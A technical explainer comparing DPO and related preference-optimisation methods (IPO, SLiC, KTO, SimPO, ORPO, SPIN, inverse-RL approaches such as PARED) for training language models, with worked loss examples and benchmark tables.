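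Comparing versions of Zephyr shows more clearly what DPO contributed. With one pass of SFT, Mistral scored 6.64. Another pass of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated responses lowered the score to 6.19, while a pass of DPO on the same dataset raised it to 7.00. The rejected responses evidently contained useful information that the model couldn't learn by imitating only the best ones. With DPO but no SFT, Mistral scored only 4.76, partly because it never learned the format of a conversation. DPO also overfitted after one pass, ranking its training pairs perfectly, but three passes produced the best model.

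A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used DPO to train Tulu 2 in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. They chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and they wanted to know whether it would work on larger models. Zephyr's settings also worked for models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. These settings included a learning rate one fortieth of the rate used for Zephyr's SFT, and they found this low rate necessary for stable training. The largest model took about seven days to train on a 512-core machine.

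The table shows results before and after DPO. AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and TydiQA measures question answering in several languages.

| Model size | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | TydiQA before | TydiQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 | 85.1 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 78.9 | 89.5 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| 70 billion | 86.6 | 95.1 | 53.6 | 35.8 |

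Scores on a broad test of knowledge changed by half a point or less. The large losses on TydiQA may have occurred because the training data were mostly in English. The 70-billion-parameter model's answers also became about 40% longer, and AI judges tend to favour long answers, so part of the gain on AlpacaEval may come from the added length.

DPO has since become one of several training stages. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Lambert names several model families from 2025 that still used DPO or a variant, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and suggests that most large laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance.

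### Credit for each token

The derivation above treats a whole response as a single choice, but a language model generates a response one token at a time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that this left open whether DPO could identify which tokens made a response good or bad. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues addressed the question in *From r to Q* (2024) by deriving the same loss with each token treated as a separate choice.

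In reinforcement learning, the action value Q is the total reward one can expect after taking an action and then acting optimally. Here the action is the next token, and the total takes the KL penalty into account. The value V of the text so far summarises the action values of all possible next tokens. The best policy chooses each token with probability

policy(token | text so far) = exp((Q − V) / beta)

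A language model already computes its probabilities in this form. It exponentiates the numbers from its last layer, called logits, and divides each result by the total. If there were only two tokens, for instance, logits of 2 and 1 would give them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. We can therefore read the logits, multiplied by beta, as action values. On this reading, every language model is the best policy for some reward, and DPO adjusts the logits until that reward fits the comparisons.

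Each token then has an implicit reward, beta times the log ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. For the best policy, this equals the token's actual reward plus the change in V that the token causes. Suppose a two-token reply earns a reward of 1 at the end, and V is 0.4 before the reply and 0.9 after its first token. The first token's implicit reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. V falls to 0 after the second token because no further reward can follow, so that token's implicit reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The first token gets most of the credit because it made a good outcome likely.

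The two implicit rewards add up to 0.6, which is the final reward minus the starting value. Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so they have the same starting value, and it cancels just as beta × ln Z(x) did. The loss is also unchanged, because a response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this kind of credit assignment in a Pythia model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had received a job offer of 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers edited a correct summary so that it mentioned 250k and a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the tokens for these false details, even though the model had trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few hand-picked examples, and the researchers call for larger studies.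 Comparisons constrain only the total reward for each response, so how well the model divides credit among tokens depends on the training data.

Under the token-level theory, searching for the most probable response from a DPO policy should also be equivalent to searching for a high reward, with the KL penalty included. The researchers tested this with beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step instead of one. Keeping five raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers took as a sign of over-optimisation.

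## How do the other direct methods differ from DPO?

DPO computes a margin, the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and puts it through a logistic loss. Other direct methods change the loss, the way they score a response, or the kind of label they need. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several methods share one form:

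loss = g(margin)

Here g can be any convex function (one whose slope never decreases) that slopes downwards at zero, so that training starts by widening the margin. Three choices of g give known methods:

- The logistic function, g(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m)), gives DPO.
- The squared function, g(m) = (m − 1)², gives identity preference optimisation (IPO).
- The hinge function, g(m) = max(0, 1 − m), gives the preference part of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

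DPO's derivation also applies to all of these methods. Tang and colleagues proved that the policy with the lowest loss is also the best policy for a reward model trained with the same function g. As with DPO, the proof applies to the exact minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach.

### When every label agrees

The choice of g matters most when labellers always prefer the same response. DPO then keeps widening the margin, although the slope of its loss shrinks from −0.5 at a margin of 0 to −0.007 at 5. The slope of IPO's loss is −2 at a margin of 0 and zero at 1. Above 1 the slope is positive, so training reduces the margin. The hinge loss has a slope of −1 up to a margin of 1 and is flat after that.

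In IPO, beta therefore determines where the difference in log ratios stops growing, even when the labels are unanimous. The margin is beta times that difference, and IPO aims for a margin of 1, so the difference stops growing at 10 when beta is 0.1 and at 1 when beta is 1. Some versions of IPO, including the one in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), aim for a margin of ½ instead, which is equivalent to doubling beta in the version that aims for 1.

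Tang and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the paper that introduced IPO. Response A always beats B and C, B always beats C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. DPO keeps raising the probability of A towards 1, whatever the value of beta. With the squared loss and beta at 1, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15.

The losses also differ when labellers disagree. If 73% of them prefer A to B, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1.0 and IPO's at 0.46. At 88%, the margins are 2.0 and 0.76. IPO's margin is the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B, so it can't exceed 1. The hinge loss is lowest at a margin of 1 for any majority short of unanimity, so its margin shows which response most labellers preferred but not the size of the majority.

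Tang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss still behaves reasonably in practice, because real preferences are almost never unanimous. But if a dataset has only one label per pair, a model that can memorise the dataset can fit every pair as if the preference were unanimous. Zephyr, for example, ranked all its training pairs correctly after one pass.

The original SLiC method differs from the hinge version above. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues give its loss as

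loss = max(0, delta − ln policy(preferred) + ln policy(rejected)) − lambda × ln policy(target)

SLiC-HF has no reference policy. The first term of its loss compares the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and it stops affecting training once the preferred response leads by a margin delta. The second term is ordinary SFT on a target response, which is either from the demonstrations or the top-ranked response from the fine-tuned model. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the gradients for the case where the target is the preferred response. Once the lead reaches delta, the rejected response has a gradient of zero, and only the SFT term still raises the probability of the preferred one.

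### Changing the labels or the score

The other well-known methods need more than a new g. Their formulas use the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

**KTO.** A user who clicks "thumbs up" has judged one response, and there may be no second response to compare it with. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) was designed for such data. Its loss for one response is

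good response: w × σ(baseline − implicit reward)

bad response: w × σ(implicit reward − baseline)

The baseline is beta times an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and w is 1. A good response with an implicit reward of 0.5 has a loss of 0.43, and raising its implicit reward to 1.2 lowers the loss to 0.27.

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Developers can set the weight w separately for good and bad responses, for example to make up for a shortage of one kind. KTO can also use comparisons by treating each pair as one good and one bad response, as *GPO* (2025) describes.

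KTO's loss flattens out when a response's implicit reward is far above or below the baseline. A good response with an implicit reward 5 below the baseline gets less than 3% of the maximum correction, while DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 almost full weight. KTO therefore largely ignores examples that strongly contradict the current policy. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model may never learn from it.

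**SimPO.** Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) scores a response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference policy:

loss = −ln σ(s × [average(preferred) − average(rejected)] − gamma)

The developer sets the scale s and the target margin gamma. Raheja and Pochhi say the averaging corrects for verbosity. Suppose a preferred response of 10 tokens has a total log-probability of −20, and a rejected response of 40 tokens has a total of −60. The preferred response has the higher total but the lower average, −2 against −1.5, so SimPO counts the pair as wrongly ordered.

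SimPO's logistic loss keeps widening the preferred response's lead even after it reaches the target margin. With s at 2 and gamma at 1, a preferred response reaches the target when it leads by 0.5 in log-probability per token, but its loss is still 0.69, the same as for a DPO pair with no margin. SimPO also has no term that ties the policy to its starting point, so developers have to limit drift in other ways, such as a low learning rate or a short training run.

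**ORPO.** Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to SFT, so that one training stage does both jobs:

loss = −ln p(preferred) − lambda × ln σ(ln [odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)])

Here p is the response's average probability per token (the geometric mean), and the odds are p / (1 − p). If p is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67. Their ratio is 1.5, so σ gives 0.6 and the preference term is 0.51. The SFT term is 0.69, and with lambda at 1 the total loss is 1.20.

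*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives saving memory as the main reason for ORPO, since a reference policy can require keeping a second copy of the model in memory. The saving is smaller if developers compute and store the reference log-probabilities in advance, as Lambert recommends for DPO.

The table gathers the methods. P and R stand for the preferred and rejected responses, and m for DPO's margin.

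| Method | Loss | Data | Reference policy | Problem it was meant to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(m) | Comparisons | Yes | Cost and difficulty of reinforcement learning |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Comparisons | Yes | Margins that grow without limit |
| SLiC | max(0, delta − ln policy(P) + ln policy(R)) − lambda × ln policy(target) | Comparisons and target responses | No | Cost and difficulty of reinforcement learning |
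| KTO | w × σ(baseline − reward) if good, w × σ(reward − baseline) if bad | Single responses labelled good or bad | Yes | Lack of paired responses |
| SimPO | −ln σ(s × [average(P) − average(R)] − gamma) | Comparisons | No | Long-winded answers and the need for a reference policy |
| ORPO | −ln p(P) − lambda × ln σ(ln [odds(P) / odds(R)]) | Comparisons | No | Separate SFT stage and reference policy |

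### Does the choice of loss matter?

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO. These comparisons can mislead, because the same value of beta restrains the policy by different amounts under different losses. Tang and colleagues tested this on summarisation, using a preference model with 11 billion parameters as the judge of true quality. The squared loss did best with beta around 1, and most of the others with beta around 10. With a suitable beta, each loss reached a similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence. In a second test, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the choice of beta again mattered more than the choice of loss.

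*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of eight methods. Every method started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same pairs. For most, the team tried at least six values of beta (or an equivalent scale) with several learning rates, and reported the best result. In the version published in 2026, the experiments took about 651 GPU-days. DPO's best beta was 0.05 for Reddit summaries and 0.003 for general instructions with a larger model, so a comparison at one fixed value would not have been very informative.

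The researchers classed DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO as pairwise, meaning that their preference terms depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. They classed APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT as pointwise, meaning that these methods also push each response's score up or down separately. ASFT, for instance, adds −ln p(preferred) to −ln(1 − p(rejected)).

In the table, the Reddit column shows the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the dataset's own. ArenaHard is a set of difficult prompts, and an AI judges the responses. The mathematics column shows the average percentage of correct answers on six tests.

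| Method | Type | Reddit, 3 billion parameters | ArenaHard, 8 billion | Mathematics, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
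| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

All eight methods improved greatly on SFT, and on Reddit summaries all but ASFT scored within about two points of each other. On the other two tests, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. The same was true of Mistral 7B on general instructions. The two groups were hard to tell apart on general instructions with the 3-billion-parameter model and on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model.

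SimPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on ArenaHard, where each score had a margin of error of nearly two points, and 1.3 points lower on mathematics. These results do not support a general ranking of the two methods, although Raheja and Pochhi assume that SimPO outperforms DPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested the scoring formula from another method, AlphaPO, in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model, the pairwise version scored 31.6% and the pointwise one 29.2%, which supports the view that the pairwise form itself helps.

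The proposed explanation is that a pairwise loss doesn't change if both responses' scores rise by the same amount. A pointwise loss does change, so the model uses some of its capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt, which doesn't help it tell good responses from bad ones. On an easy task the model has enough capacity for both, and on a very hard one neither kind of loss works well. Experiments with tiny networks fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis. KTO also scores responses separately, but it was not among the eight methods, so the result may not apply to it.

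The study also tested ORPO's main selling point, its single training stage. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, one-stage ORPO scored 14.8%. Running SFT first and then training on the preference term alone raised the score to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Using only 10% of the roughly 208,000 conversations for SFT, the methods still reached at least 95% of their full-data scores.

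### Online and iterative DPO

All these comparisons used fixed datasets. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the dataset. Online DPO, which Raychev and colleagues used in their story-writing experiments, avoids this by repeating three steps: the current policy generates responses, a labeller picks a preferred and a rejected one, and the DPO loss updates the policy.

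Iterative DPO does the same in larger rounds, often using thousands of pairs before the policy generates new responses. Either version can replace the DPO loss with IPO or another pairwise loss.

People can rarely label pairs fast enough for this, so the labeller is often a reward model or a language model acting as judge. The method then has a separate reward model again, with its errors, but still needs no value network. The policy learns only which response won, not by how much, so scores of 1.40 and 0.20 produce the same training pair as scores of 1.40 and 1.39.

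Tang and colleagues give a mathematical reason for training on responses sampled from the current policy. Near the start of training, smooth direct losses act partly as a penalty on the squared difference between the two responses' log ratios. If the responses come from the current policy, this penalty pushes in the same direction as the KL penalty in two-stage RLHF. With a fixed dataset, the squared penalty can shrink while the KL divergence does not.

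Developers can also combine existing comparison pairs with new samples. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) add a direct loss on existing pairs to a variant of GRPO, which trains on scored responses from the current policy. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two losses. They report that, in safety training, the existing pairs made the policy less likely to exploit the reward model's errors.

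### Choosing actions instead of words

A sequence model can also choose the actions of a robot or a game character. People then compare short clips of behaviour, as in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, who assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. This assumption can fail when a robot earns a reward only for reaching a door and doesn't reach it in either clip. Both clips then have a total reward of zero, but a viewer will probably prefer the one in which the robot walks towards the door.

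*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that people judge how good each action was compared with the best the robot could have done from there. This is the action's advantage, Q − V in the notation of the token-level theory of DPO. If the objective rewards some randomness in the policy, the best policy's advantage for an action is a constant, alpha, times the logarithm of the action's probability. The policy can therefore stand in for the reward model, much as in DPO. Leaving out a factor that gives later actions less weight, the basic loss is

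loss = −ln σ(alpha × [sum of ln policy(action) in the preferred clip − the same sum in the rejected clip])

Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and gives the two in the rejected clip 0.3 and 0.4. The products for the two clips are 0.30 and 0.12. With alpha at 1, the predicted chance that a viewer picks the preferred clip is 0.30 / 0.42, or 71%, and the loss is 0.34.

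A language model's next state is the old text plus the new token, but a robot that pushes a cup may or may not knock it over. The loss includes the probabilities of the robot's actions but not of what happens next, so it does not require a model of the cup. It can also compare clips that start from different situations, whereas DPO compares responses to the same prompt.

A decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from earlier states, earlier actions, and a target for the total future reward. Comparisons don't provide this total, but developers can drop the target and train the model's action probabilities with the same loss.

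## What can be learned from demonstrations alone?

Two-stage RLHF and most direct methods need someone to judge responses. Demonstrations need only a person or model who can write a good answer, and SFT trains the model to give that answer a higher probability. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning. For example, a program records what a skilled driver does in each situation and learns to predict the driver's next action. A model trained this way never practises recovering from its own mistakes and never sees a bad response marked as bad.

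### How small errors add up

During SFT, the model predicts each token after text that the demonstrator wrote, but when it answers a user, it continues text that it wrote itself. One odd token can lead to a passage unlike any demonstration, where the model is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in 2010. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth one point, and the model has a chance ε of leaving the demonstrator's path at each step. In the worst case it never finds its way back, so a mistake costs every remaining point:

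expected loss ≈ ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] ≈ ε × H² / 2

With ε at 0.001, the model loses about 5 points over 100 steps and about 19 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it could recover immediately from every mistake, it would lose only 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

One remedy is to let the model act, then ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the model reaches. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this makes the loss grow only in proportion to length, provided mistakes are recoverable. For a language model, this would mean paying writers to continue the model's own flawed drafts.

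Foster and colleagues also proved that plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, can often avoid a reward shortfall that grows with the square of the response's length. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to length. If the total reward has a fixed range, as when a judge gives one score to a whole response, the shortfall need not grow with length. In the worst case, it still grows with the square of length when the demonstrator's choices vary and every step earns its own reward.

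The proof assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator exactly and that training finds the best fit. In their 2026 review, Zeng and colleagues note that training a neural network cannot guarantee the best fit, and they know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance. However, Foster and colleagues found that the loss did not grow with length in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Their simplified tests on language showed largely the same result, but less clearly. Researchers who propose alternatives to SFT still cite the claim that loss grows with the square of the length, but this is a weak argument when people judge responses as a whole.

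### No information about bad responses

SFT's other weakness, which is harder to dismiss, is that it doesn't lower the probability of other responses according to their quality. Their probability falls only because probabilities add up to 1 and training raises that of the demonstration. If the demonstration is "Closed Sundays", the model can't learn from that example alone that "Open Sundays" is a worse answer than "Not open on Sundays".

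The loss used in SFT adds to the problem. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything that demonstrators write. Suppose demonstrators give answers A and B half the time each and never give the bad answer C. A model that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.22, while one with probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 has a divergence of 1.27. SFT therefore favours the model that gives the bad answer one time in five over the one that never gives it.

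Putting the model's distribution first reverses this ranking, because it penalizes responses that demonstrators would not write. But computing the penalty requires samples from the model and an estimate of how likely the demonstrators were to write them.

### Finding a reward behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to the best possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem in which everything but the reward is specified. Since developers know exactly how each token changes the text, they can sample as many responses as they like and learn from ones that nobody demonstrated.

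Inferring a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every response makes every response optimal, including the demonstrator's. Less trivially, if every good email to a professor is polite and begins "Dear Professor", a reward for either feature explains the demonstrations.

The maximum-entropy approach narrows the choice by picking the most spread-out distribution over responses that has the same average features as the demonstrations. This adds no preferences beyond those in the data. Suppose there are three possible replies, where A and B are polite and C is curt, and demonstrators are polite 80% of the time. Probabilities of 0.8, 0 and 0.2 for A, B and C would match that average, and so would 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Maximum entropy picks the second set because nothing in the data favours A over B.

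In the chosen distribution, each response's probability is always proportional to exp(reward). Here, a reward of 0.69 for politeness makes each polite reply twice as likely as the curt one. A reward of zero no longer fits, because it would predict politeness only 67% of the time. Zeng and colleagues explain that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, finding this distribution is the same as finding the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The method still can't separate two features that always occur together, such as politeness and the phrase "Dear Professor".

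### An alternating game

For language models, researchers replace the equal starting probabilities with the reference policy's. The task is then to find a reward whose best policy, after the usual KL penalty, gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The direction in which to change the reward model's parameters is

(1 / beta) × [average ∇r over demonstrations − average ∇r over the policy's samples]

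In the example, an untrained policy is polite 67% of the time and the demonstrators are polite 80% of the time, so the reward for politeness rises. Once the policy is also polite 80% of the time, the two averages cancel and learning stops.

In practice, developers alternate between two steps:

1. The reward model trains on pairs, each with a demonstration as the preferred response and a sample from the current policy as the rejected one. It usually uses the same logistic loss as in two-stage RLHF.
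2. The policy trains to earn a higher reward, with a KL penalty, and then supplies new samples.

The reward model learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's samples, while the policy learns to produce samples that are harder to tell from demonstrations. The procedure assumes that the demonstration is always better than the sample, an assumption that becomes less reliable as the policy improves.

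Zeng and colleagues expect this method to generalise better than SFT because the policy must be optimal for some reward. But the derivation of DPO implies that every policy is optimal for some reward, so this requirement alone rules out no policy. With a fully flexible reward model and perfect training, the method would produce the same policy as SFT. Any advantage must come from how the reward model generalises from limited data, or from training the policy on its own responses.

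*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the game on two tasks. For summarisation, a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had already gone through RLHF wrote 10,000 summaries as demonstrations. The policy had 1 billion parameters and was trained with PPO. An AI judge preferred the policy's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after the game. The learned reward also became better at predicting human choices between summaries, although the demonstrations came from a model trained on such choices.

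For dialogue, the researchers started with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and used conversations from UltraChat, a dataset written by an OpenAI model, as demonstrations. They used online DPO for the policy step. Two rounds raised the MT-Bench score from 5.37 to 6.60 and the average on six public tests of knowledge and reasoning from 60.0% to 62.8%.

### Self-play without a reward model

DPO's substitution works in this game too. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used it to remove the reward model. Their method, SPIN, has the loss

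loss = −ln σ(beta × ln [policy(demonstration) / previous policy(demonstration)] − beta × ln [policy(sample) / previous policy(sample)])

This is the DPO loss with a demonstration as the preferred response. The policy from the previous round both writes the rejected response and serves as the reference policy. One example prompt asks how most commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration includes a caveat about lacking current data before suggesting buses, while the model's own response gives exact percentages. Training on this pair can teach the model to avoid false precision, which SFT on the demonstration alone would not specifically target.

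Chen and colleagues started with a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat and applied SPIN using 50,000 of the same conversations. The average on the six public tests rose from 58.1% to 63.2%, and the MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. More SFT on the original data did not improve the scores and sometimes lowered them. On the public tests, SPIN roughly matched a model trained with DPO on 62,000 additional comparisons.

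SPIN's gains may be fragile. When Zeng and colleagues used it as a baseline in their 2025 study, the model's MT-Bench score rose to 6.16 after the first round and fell to 3.29 after the second. This shows that SPIN can be unstable, but the drop may not be typical, because they were testing a rival method and may not have found the best settings for SPIN.

### A reward made of named features

A neural reward model can pick up on anything that distinguishes demonstrations from samples, including irrelevant quirks of the writer. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restricted the reward to features that a developer can inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers:

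- helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored from 1 to 10 by Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical program finds from words that tend to occur together
- length in tokens

A discriminator then estimates the probability D that a response is a demonstration, using logistic regression on the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is ln D, which is −0.22 when D is 0.8 and −1.61 when D is 0.2. During training, the program keeps refitting the discriminator to the policy's latest responses.

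The demonstrations came from AI models, despite the paper's title. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. The experiment used a separate discriminator for each audience but a single policy for both.

The researchers first used the reward to pick the best of 16 candidate responses. The discriminator scored a demonstration above another model's response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But an AI judge preferred the selected response to a random alternative only 58% of the time. The 16 candidates were similar, so selecting among them could make little difference. Part of the discriminator's accuracy may also have come from recognising the style of GPT-5.1, which wrote the demonstrations. When GPT-5.1 wrote both responses, but only one with the special instructions for demonstrations, accuracy fell to 68%.

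Training a policy on the reward worked better. The table shows how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred each trained policy to the original model, excluding ties. "Direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator. DPO used demonstrations as the preferred responses and previously saved Qwen samples as the rejected ones.

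| Method | Qwen 3B | Qwen 3B, after SFT | Gemma 4B | Gemma 4B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0 | | 50.1 | |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 | 47.1 | 54.2 |
| Direct reward | 72.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 | 75.9 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 | 51.7 | 61.8 |

With Qwen, PARED after SFT did best, although its lead over DPO is within the margin of error. Training directly on the two scores made the fine-tuned Qwen worse, so the demonstrations contributed something the scores lacked. But with Gemma, training directly on the scores clearly worked best. DPO was at a disadvantage in that comparison because its rejected responses came from a different model.

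PARED helped when demonstrations were scarce. With 500 demonstrations, Qwen scored 57.9% after SFT alone and 65.5% after SFT and PARED. In another test, with 4,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2 for a general audience, SFT scored 56.1% and PARED without SFT scored 71.7%. These gains don't come from demonstrations alone, because two of the eight features are judgments from a model nine times the policy's size.

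The named features also made one failure easy to diagnose. When the discriminator was fitted once and then frozen, the reward had large positive weights on length. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminator ranked the policy's responses above the demonstrations about 92% of the time, but the win rate was only 58.1%. With regular refitting, responses averaged about 650 tokens at the end.

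### Demonstrations, comparisons and the demonstrator's skill

A person writing a demonstration can choose any response they are able to write, so a demonstration can show the model a good answer that it would almost never produce. A comparison ranks only two responses, and both may be bad. But it does show which one is worse, while the methods in this section have to assume that the policy's own sample is worse than the demonstration.

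Reward models trained on demonstrations have different strengths from those trained on comparisons. On the original RewardBench, which tests reward models on pairs of responses, Zeng and colleagues report average accuracies of 69.8% for a model trained on UltraChat demonstrations, 71.2% for one trained on UltraFeedback comparisons and 72.6% for one trained on both. The demonstration-only model did much better than the comparison-only model on reasoning (88% against 69%) but scored 49% on safety, no better than guessing. One possible reason is that a reward model can learn from demonstrations when a refusal is the better response only if they include refusals.

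Imitation also limits how good the policy can become. Chen and colleagues proved that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the policy's distribution matches that of the demonstrations. Training then has no difference between the two to learn from, so the policy stops improving, even if the demonstrator was mediocre.

A policy trained on an inferred reward might outperform the human demonstrator, as Syed and Schapire showed in 2007 (cited in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026). In the example of the polite replies, demonstrators were polite 80% of the time, which gave politeness a reward of 0.69 with beta at 1. Keeping that reward and halving beta produces a policy that is polite 89% of the time. This is an improvement if the curt replies were lapses, but not if the demonstrators had good reasons for them, and the demonstrations alone don't show which is the case.

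A policy that goes beyond the demonstrator also optimises its reward past the point where the demonstrations can correct it. PARED's frozen discriminator allowed this, and the policy learned to write long responses.

None of these results shows a language model surpassing its demonstrator. The summarisation policy of Zeng and colleagues won 33% of its comparisons with the demonstrator, and Wiliński and colleagues did not compare their policies with their demonstrator, GPT-5.1. In their study, PARED raised the fine-tuned Qwen's win rate from 79.0% to 85.8% while moving its features further from the demonstrations, so closer imitation can't explain the gain. It may instead reflect the judge's preference for the new style. In both studies the demonstrator was a much stronger model than the policy, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the policy's own ability limited performance.

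## Are the two routes equivalent, and which works better?

Two-stage RLHF and DPO maximise the same objective, and they reach the same policy under ideal conditions, which Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Labellers must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons must be unlimited, and training must find the exact optimum. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, and the policy model must be able to represent the best policy for that reward.

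*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for limited data. If the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express implicitly, and the network can represent the policy with the lowest DPO loss, both routes lead to the same policy. This holds however few comparisons there are and whichever responses they cover, so misleading comparisons cause the same errors in both.

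They also found that SPIN, the self-play method for demonstrations, makes the same average update as SFT if it samples from the current policy and uses a linear loss instead of its logistic one. Any advantage of SPIN over SFT must therefore come from something else, such as the shape of the loss.

Real models rarely meet these conditions. For example, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model much smaller than their largest policy, so the two networks almost certainly could not represent the same rewards.

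### When one of the models is too weak

Shi and colleagues still assumed unlimited data and studied what happens when a network cannot represent its target. They scored each policy by its true reward minus beta times the KL divergence.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | The routes are equal | DPO is at least as good |
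| Policy is too weak | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is too weak, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then find the best policy that the network can represent. DPO may settle on a worse one, because it chooses the policy that best predicts comparisons. Suppose the reference policy gives replies A, B and C equal probability, beta is 1, and the best policy would give them 60%, 39% and 1%. The network can represent only two policies:

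- Policy 1 gives the replies 60%, 39.99% and 0.01%.
- Policy 2 gives them 45%, 54% and 1%.

On the objective, policy 1 falls 0.01 short of the best policy and policy 2 falls 0.05 short, so RLHF selects policy 1. But policy 1 implies that people prefer C to A about once in 6,000 comparisons, when they do so once in 61. This error barely lowers the objective, because policy 1 almost never produces C, but it raises DPO's loss, because C appears in two thirds of the comparisons between different replies. The loss is 0.05 above its minimum for policy 1 and 0.02 above it for policy 2, so DPO selects policy 2.

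Sampling new responses during training does not always solve this problem. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

When the reward model is too weak to represent the preferences but the policy is not, RLHF loses information that was in the comparisons. For example, a reward model that can't detect sarcasm gives a sincere apology and a sarcastic one the same score, and training the policy on that score can't recover the difference. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy can still learn the difference.

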